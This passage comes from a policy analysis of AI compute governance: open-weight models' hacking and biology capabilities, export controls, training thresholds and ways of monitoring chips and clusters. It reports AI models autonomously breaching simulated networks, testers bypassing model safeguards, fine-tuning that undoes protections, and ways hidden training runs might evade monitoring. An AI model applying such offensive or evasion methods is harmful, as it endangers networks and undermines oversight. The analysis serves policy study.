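These sums buy very little hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent five or six H100s at $2 an hour each. Holding the model in memory may take more chips, but many users share the chips in a data centre. So the compute needed for one attack is no obstacle, and only the lack of the weights or unrestricted access to the model holds outsiders back.

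Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start. Alert defenders might have stopped the models. But most companies do not have a security team watching day and night, and somebody running a downloaded model would not face OpenAI's safeguards either.

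No open-weight model is known to have solved Zero Energy. In July, the AI Security Institute compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small network with planted weaknesses. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when the institute measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

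The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At two FLOP per active weight per token, one H100 would do the arithmetic for DeepSeek's attempt in about seven hours, although it takes at least eleven H100s to hold the model in memory.

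Open-weight models had not yet matched the large jump closed models made in the spring. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in April, and a newer version later completed both networks the AI Security Institute was using at the time. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts after testers gave it initial access to the network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

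A downloadable model could therefore sometimes do what no model had done four months earlier. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, places K3 significantly below the newest closed models. The difference was largest in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, 32.2 percent for K3 and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

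The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. This is plausible because closed developers try to block answers about exploits, so a student model would be trained on few such answers. If so, blocking those answers slows the spread of the skill, though it does not stop the spread of general ability.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete with 80 percent reliability doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long, so even a short lag may make a large difference in what an attacker can do.

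OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November. If the lag of four to seven months holds, a downloadable model of similar hacking ability will appear between March and June 2027. The lag of eight to ten months from private tests would put it between July and September. Such a model could also appear sooner, because GPT-6 Astra came out earlier and already had the skill. The institute warns that its lag does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the most recent jumps, and it treats the interval as time for defenders to prepare.

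A developer can also weaken the skill before releasing a model. In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the planned release of its weights. Maier calls Moonshot unusually frank about how it measured and cut the model's ability to write exploits. Weakening a skill may last longer than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it to the model again. But further training can do that, and anyone who downloaded the original Kimi K3 weights can still use them.

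### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner, although the possible harm is greater. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises the UK institute's findings from more than 30 models. The models far surpassed experts with doctorates in some parts of chemistry and biology, and testers could bypass every model's safeguards.

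Open-weight models have since passed the level of general ability at which companies began to worry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because of concerns about dangerous biological knowledge. That model scores 143 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released eight months later, scores 148. If dangerous biological knowledge rises with general ability, outsiders can already download a model that would have worried Anthropic in 2025.

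That is uncertain, because the index contains little biology. Open-weight models have tended to do worse on specialist knowledge than on reasoning, and the AI Security Institute says that its hacking results allow no conclusions about other skills. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to test what a malicious user might achieve. This version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk, and only slightly better than existing open-weight models. The best open-weight models have improved a great deal since that test.

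Building a weapon also takes more than knowledge. As Puri points out, someone whose AI model designs a virus still needs a laboratory to make it. But a model could help a novice avoid mistakes in the laboratory, so this obstacle may weaken as models improve.

Specialised biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text, raise a different problem because they have never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, has fewer than 100 million weights and runs on a single gaming graphics card. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion weights and took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights in 2025. To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of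 its training data. Further training could undo some of this protection, as with other safeguards on downloadable models.

These tools mostly help people who are already experts. They do not explain laboratory work to novices, and their designs may fail in testing. A skilled group could use a general model to run one of these tools and interpret its output, and the general model would then probably account for most of the hardware required.

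President Biden's 2023 executive order accounted for the difference in scale by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in six months without any further gain in efficiency.

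## What an advantage in compute still buys

A better training method may eventually let a group with sixteen H100s reproduce a dangerous capability, but it also lets a company with 100,000 H100s train a stronger model. Chip controls can therefore still affect who has the best models and who can run the most copies of them, even if they fail to stop a capability from spreading.

### The access effect and the performance effect

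*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that every actor gets more performance from the same budget. Budgets are measured in dollars, so cheaper chips contribute as well as better software. Training a program to recognise 93 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

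The main example has three actors with fixed budgets: a large investor, a company with moderate means and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond X.

Suppose training X takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and the large investor can use 10^26 FLOP on a training run, the company 10^25 and the individual 10^23. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, the large investor can train X after one year, the company after two and the individual after four. By then, the large investor's 10^26 FLOP can do what would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, which is 1,000 times what X requires today.

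If everyone uses the same methods, the formula for a small group's wait also gives the time by which any actor with less compute trails the leader:

ln R ÷ ln g years,

where R is the ratio of their compute and g, as before, is the yearly fall in the compute needed. A tenfold advantage is worth one year when g is 10, but 2.1 years when g is 3 and nine months when g is 20. Faster software progress therefore shortens the head start. Doubling the ratio adds only 3.6 months at the central rate of 10× a year.

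### Whether the leader can keep using its extra compute

The example understates the leader's advantage because it assumes that budgets stay fixed and that everyone learns of new methods at once. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, and few others could raise their spending that fast. Leading developers have also stopped publishing most of their methods. On the other hand, the example assumes that actors can use only models they train themselves, which leaves out published weights, stolen weights and distillation.

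The leader also needs a task on which additional compute still improves performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now adds almost nothing on that task. At such a ceiling, efficiency gains still let more actors reach the same performance (the access effect) but no longer raise the leader's performance (the performance effect), so smaller actors catch up. The application can also set the ceiling, even when the technology could still improve. For example, an application that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands does not benefit from recognising rarer words.

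AI as a whole shows no sign of such a ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Individual harmful tasks may have low ceilings, though. Once a small model can write a convincing phishing email, a better model adds little for the criminal. But in direct contests such as algorithmic trading, a slightly better model can take most of the winnings.

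### How much of frontier performance comes from compute

The best statistical case for compute is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted

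ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model.

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term captures methods that spread across the field, the developer term a company's own advantage, and the model term whatever remains. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which increases by b, or 0.79, when compute grows tenfold.

Dividing any of the other terms by b converts it into compute. The period term for the newest models is 0.69, so shared progress since the earliest models had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.4× a year, close to the slow rate for software progress.

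At the frontier, compute grew far more than that. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first period, 30.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last, 84.6 percent. By the estimates Mertens and colleagues used, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute.

Methods mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The table shows what contributed to each change in log-odds.

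| Source of the change | Best model (Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5) | Smallest model scoring 15% (Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning and distilling a larger model, and the 50-fold figure excludes the larger model's training. Part of the access effect therefore depended on someone having already done a bigger training run.

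The frontier result relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. An overestimate would make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as it does in the table (−1.3). If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of that compute and b were unchanged, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be the largest in the table. Compute also remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such outside estimates. But the analysis treats methods already in use in the first period, including the Transformer, as part of the baseline, so it doesn't measure their contribution.

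A more serious limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, because they don't record how much compute those models use while answering. When those models were included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. According to Epoch AI, the frontier for models without reasoning has risen by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 overall, so Mertens and colleagues measured the kind of model that was improving more slowly. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and xAI's Grok 3 both score 139 and came out within a month of each other in early 2025. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Grok 3 an estimated 3.5 × 10^26, almost 90 times as much.

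For 2025 and 2026, Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent gains is probably the better guide, even though it comes from one company. It conflicts with the earlier result partly because Kaplan was comparing algorithms only with the compute used in training runs, and developers also use compute for experiments and inference. A government estimating what its chip advantage is worth should count all of this compute, not only the largest training run.

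### What quantity buys when quality is equal

If two developers have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, that developer can run ten times as many copies. This matters for work that divides into separate tasks, such as checking millions of lines of code. The developer can also make more attempts at each hard problem or let the model reason about it for longer.

Developers with more chips can also run more experiments. This advantage grows as AI takes over research, because AI researchers need chips to run too. Outsiders know little about how developers divide their chips between research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making this allocation public, along with the share of research that AI performs.

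A company with more compute can also serve more customers, which earns it more money to spend on chips. Customers who build its model into their work may stay even after a rival catches up.

### When a lead offsets what others can do

A leading developer could use its better models, or its larger number of copies, to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues suggest that it find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. At the speed and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in in the British test, 5,500 H100s could test 100,000 networks of similar difficulty in about two months, while an attacker with sixteen H100s could test about 300 in that time. If a downloadable equivalent appears four to ten months after the original, defenders would have time to run the tests before most attackers get the model.

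After finding the flaws, people still have to repair them without breaking the systems that hospitals and banks depend on, and an attacker can target any network that nobody has repaired. A lead in compute helps here only if defenders use the time it gives them and the owners of weak networks accept help.

An advantage in compute also helps against harms that grow with the number of copies an attacker runs. Someone with one server cannot watch a whole population or hold millions of conversations at once, but a government with a large cluster can. Chip controls therefore leave the most chips with the actors most able to do this kind of harm.

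A lead in compute offers much less protection when one copy of a model is enough to cause serious harm. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a protein model cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Even if a better model did find one, somebody would have to test, manufacture and distribute it while people were dying. If defences stop 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is still about 40 percent. The defender's thousandfold advantage in chips helps only to the extent that it increases the share of attempts stopped. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such "offence-dominant" capabilities before they become common.

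### How large the American lead is

Whether export controls preserve a lead depends first on how large the lead is, and published estimates vary widely. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

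Other measures show only a small gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October.

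A 6 percent gap in scores can still mean a lag of months. The best models scored a little over 150 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, so 6 percent is about 9 points. The top score rises 14 points a year, so a 9-point gain takes nearly eight months. The other indices use different scales, so this conversion is only illustrative. Chinese models have also done much worse on hacking tests with private questions than on public rankings. They seem to be seven or eight months behind in general ability, and further behind in some skills.

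That lag is close to what the difference in compute would predict. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, that ratio corresponds to a lag of just under nine months. The match could be a coincidence, since distillation shortens the lag, secrecy lengthens it, and estimates of the ratio vary. But it fits a simple explanation in which Chinese and American developers are about equally efficient and the remaining gap comes from chips.

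### Three readings of Chinese efficiency

Some analysts take DeepSeek's success as evidence that the export controls have failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling weakens the controls, that better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and that economic benefits go to whoever spreads AI through society fastest, not only to whoever has the best model. The Cipher Brief adds that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency and self-reliance. Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell them speeds up the development of its own industry.

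The performance effect weakens the point about algorithms, because American developers can apply the same savings to more chips. Chatham House itself would keep controls on compute and add compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on who can query powerful models, arguing that evading all of these is harder than evading one. Its point about spreading AI through the economy is stronger, since a small model that millions of firms use may be worth more than a frontier model that few can afford.

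Supporters of tighter controls ask what the developers of these efficient Chinese models would do with more chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says compute is probably the decisive factor. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a large and growing Chinese deficit in compute, which developers try to overcome by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and extracting capabilities from American models. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, want Congress to close the loopholes. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are aimed more at AI than at semiconductors, so the compute gap is a better measure of their success than China's progress in chipmaking.

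Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without export controls, so a good Chinese model can't settle whether the controls work. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners at parity with China in models but dominant in chips and cloud computing. Critics of the controls can cite the parity, and supporters can cite the dominance. Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages suggest that the controls hold developers back, but Brookings attributes the shortage partly to limited capital.

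The third view is that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. This view fits the evidence best, though the value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and what happens during it.

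### How much time tighter controls would buy

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The table gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. The last two columns convert each ratio into a head start using the formula given earlier.

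| Policy | Year | China's chip production | US advantage | Head start at 10× a year | Head start at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 2027 | | 7× | 10 months | 8 months |
| Transactional | 2030 | Grows slowly | 5× | 8 months | 6 months |
| Transactional | 2030 | Grows quickly | 3× | 6 months | 4 months |
| Strict | 2027 | | 12× | 13 months | 10 months |
| Strict | 2030 | Grows slowly | 17× | 15 months | 11 months |
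| Strict | 2030 | Grows quickly | 5× | 8 months | 6 months |

In 2027, the strict policy gains about three months at the central rate. By 2030, it gains between two and seven months, depending on how well China makes its own chips. But if strict controls make China build up its industry faster, as Huang warned, then the 2030 comparison should be between slow growth under the transactional policy and fast growth under the strict one. The advantage is 5× in both cases, so the strict policy has gained nothing by then.

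Other estimates allow for larger differences. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that a complete ban on chip exports to China in 2026, with no smuggling, would give the United States 31 times as much new AI compute as China. Selling China Nvidia's B30A, a reduced version of its leading chip, would cut that ratio to less than four. If these ratios lasted long enough to apply to each country's whole stock of chips, they would be worth 18 and 7 months respectively. The estimate for a complete ban assumes perfect enforcement, which the United States has never come close to.

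The main disagreement is over whether a lead of a few months matters. Rhodium Group traces it to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think fully automated research could give the leader a decisive advantage, so even a few months' lead would be very valuable. Huang and others see automated research as one more step in ordinary progress, which would leave China about as far behind as it is now. The answer depends on whether returns to AI research are high enough for progress to speed itself up. Some current estimates are above that threshold and others are below it.

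Anthropic's side also argues that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. A country thirteen months ahead could slow its own development for six months to improve safety and still be ahead, whereas a country six months ahead would lose its entire lead. According to Rhodium Group, fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep the United States from fully committing to either policy.

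## Whether rules based on hardware can be adjusted

Governments can respond to efficiency gains by tightening existing rules. They can lower a training threshold, extend export controls to rented chips or monitor smaller clusters, and a group of states could agree to ban large training runs. But as the compute needed for a given capability falls, all of these measures have to cover more people to have the same effect.

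### Lowering a training threshold

To keep covering models of the same capability, a compute threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed to train them. At the central rate of 10× a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP must drop to 10^24 in two years. If lawmakers leave it at 10^26, it will by then exempt models that would take up to 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods.

The table gives the time until each lower limit is enough compute to do what takes 10^26 FLOP today. The rental cost assumes $2 per H100 per hour.

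| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed for three months | Rental cost | Time at 3× a year | At 10× | At 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million | now | now | now |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.4 million | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^23 | 32 | $140,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |

Few companies can spend $140 million on a single training run, but a university with a large grant could reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. That threshold would cover all eight of the leading open-weight models that Epoch AI compared, as well as the biological model Evo 2. Safety reports and risk assessments that cost a large company very little could take up much of a small team's time.

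Lawmakers would also have to act unusually fast. If software efficiency improves 10× a year, a limit becomes twice as loose as intended in less than four months. They could instead write a formula into the law, but nobody knows the right rate. After two years, a formula assuming 3× a year would set the limit at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than forty times the 2.5 × 10^23 set by one assuming 20×. The EU's AI Act lets officials change its threshold but, as Ansari notes, gives no formula for updating it.

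Some experts want to raise the European threshold instead, and Ansari cites a recommendation to move it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. This makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the leading developers, whose training runs have been growing. Catching every model above a certain level of danger requires lowering the threshold, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

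Critics of thresholds raise a more basic objection, that training compute predicts risk badly. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, matched Grok 3 with a small fraction of Grok 3's training compute. Better data, post-training and longer reasoning can all make a model more dangerous while adding little to its training compute. A fixed number written into law doesn't account for these differences and soon goes out of date.

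Defenders of thresholds usually reply that a threshold is only a first filter. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and regulators can then review models that exceed the threshold more closely. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a closer review can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which get no further review, and efficiency gains increase the number of such models.

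### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the law

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took "considerably less", according to the announcement as quoted by backslashN. Models below that amount are not frontier models under California's SB 53. The law already counts compute used for later fine-tuning, and Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so counting compute more broadly would not make these models meet the definition.

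Anthropic probably still has duties under SB 53, because training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than that. The law's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so high revenue alone does not bring a company under the law. A rival that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never used more than 10^26 FLOP on a model would therefore not be covered, however capable its models were. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

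European law is less exposed to efficiency gains. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, however little compute it used, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users.

Anthropic has called for a lower limit too. IT之家 reports that the company called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because they relied on the higher figure alone. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks the company trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures.

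At the central rate, however, a tenfold cut offsets only one year of progress, so by June 2027 the limit Anthropic proposed in June 2026 will be as loose as 10^26 FLOP was at the time of the proposal. Restricting the limit to large developers exempts universities and start-ups, but efficiency gains also help these groups reach dangerous capabilities.

### Chips rented in other countries

Export controls on physical chips leave a gap if a company can rent the same chips abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tried to narrow this gap with an interim rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply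 a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it rates about 16,000. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s could do 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months and repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months.

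The measure adjusts for faster chips, since fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold of 12 million units, but it doesn't adjust for better software. If software efficiency improved 10× a year, the bureau would have to cut the threshold to 120,000 units within two years to keep the same capability out of reach. That is about one server with eight H100s. Data centres would then have to investigate the owners of very small customers, which would be a heavy burden for a business that rents out thousands of servers.

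Customers could also divide their work among operators. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and trains across them with the low-communication methods described earlier.

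The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case instead of imposing a ban, so the rule's effect depends on how many the bureau grants. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. Data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence, and operators have to check each customer's direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the sales.

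In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had instead loosened the rules, replacing a presumption that the government would refuse to license certain chips for China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States, and require the buyer to screen remote users.

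A limit based on a ratio suits a government that wants to keep a lead, because software progress does not make the limit outdated. If both countries had only these chips, the American advantage would stay at 2× or more. But when the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, a twofold advantage amounts to a lead of less than four months, and the limit does nothing to stop the other country from reaching a particular capability.

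### Monitoring smaller clusters

The work of finding and checking owners grows quickly as the minimum size for registering a cluster falls. A register can start with companies that governments already know, but those companies hold only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. If all 16 million were in clusters of 3,200, there would be 5,000 clusters to register. There would be 50,000 if each cluster had 320, and 500,000 if each had 32. The real numbers would be much lower because most chips are in very large data centres.

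Cloud companies already record much of the information needed to monitor rented chips, including how many a customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari rates monitoring with these records as possible now, and reports that software has used such signals to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

That accuracy is less useful when training is rare, because most alarms would be false. Suppose 1 percent of a million jobs are AI training and the software correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind of job. It would correctly flag 9,500 training jobs and wrongly flag 49,500 others, so about five in six alarms would be false. The cloud customers in the tests were also not trying to hide. Nobody has systematically measured how well the method works against someone who disguises a training run, and it works less well when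 the run is spread over several providers. Identity checks have a similar weakness, since a customer refused by one provider can go to another.

Power use can reveal large private clusters, but small ones are easy to miss. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. The power used by sixteen H100s would not stand out in an office building. Even at larger sites, an inspector couldn't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone. They would have to enter the building or look at the computers' records, and would find mostly lawful work.

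Meters inside the chips could make such inspections less intrusive. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip count down a usage allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Another design uses a separate processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A third would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but these are easier to tamper with because Nvidia built them to find faults.

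Efficiency gains may undermine the meters before they are in wide use. Developing and widely deploying them would take at least five and a half years, by the estimate cited earlier. Over that time, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 420-fold, even at the slow rate of 3× a year. Chips sold before then would have no meters, and a few of them could eventually do what hundreds do now.

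Tracking chips as they leave the factory avoids some of these problems, because few factories make them. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He would also require new chips to confirm their location in order to work, and would steer small buyers towards cloud services so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

But a tracking system has to be extremely accurate. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of the chips now in operation, the equivalent of 16,000 H100s would still be missing. A single owner who collected them all could do 5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so the immediate danger is smaller than this suggests. However, each tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the number of chips needed for the same result by a factor of ten.

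Another way to restrict training is to limit the memory in unmonitored clusters. Training is usually estimated to need 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a cluster with 320 GB can train a model with 20 billion weights. The same cluster can run a model with about 600 billion weights at 4 bits each. To stop a group from running a given model, the limit would therefore have to be about 32 times lower than the one that stops the group from training it. A limit that low would affect home computers and ordinary business servers. Someone could also move data structures used in training into a server's ordinary memory, which would slow training, so the limit would have to include that memory too.

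Monitoring inference is the most intrusive of these measures. Barnett mentions looking for prohibited work, such as weapons development, and verifying that chips run only approved models. The first could require access to people's private questions and documents. The second reveals less about users but lets an authority decide which models they may run. Either could work in a large data centre whose operator cooperates, but applying them to every machine that can run a dangerous open-weight model would mean monitoring computers in offices and, eventually, homes.

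### A treaty that limits training and research

*The Closing Window* starts from a draft international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025. Under the agreement, states would ban large training runs, monitor data centres, and restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade, such as work on general AI capabilities or on training across scattered chips. People could still use existing models.

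Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. By the formula for a small group's wait, slowing research can delay a secret project more than finding most of its chips would. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and the project has 320 H100s, which can do 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, the project would wait 2.4 years until it could train the model with one year of computing. Inspectors who found nine-tenths of its chips would add one year. Slowing progress from 10× to 3× a year would add 2.6 years, and slowing it to 1.5× would extend the total wait to almost 14 years.

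A cap on training compute would not slow research much by itself, because researchers can develop many new methods with only a few chips. The proposed restrictions therefore have to apply to people as well as chips. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a state would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

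That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research. It may already be weakening, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The plan allows people to use existing models because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous, but his definition of catastrophically dangerous models includes any that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. If current models meet that definition, the treaty would need to monitor their use from the start, which he thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

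Anthropic's disclosure has made some supporters of treaties more pessimistic. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter replied that secret projects now looked easier, so a pause could not last as long. If frontier models needed a third of the compute that treaty planners had assumed, a pause would be about six months shorter if software efficiency improved 10× a year, and one year shorter if it improved 3× a year. Vladimir Nesov answered that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might take 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods, which is well beyond what a small hidden cluster could supply.

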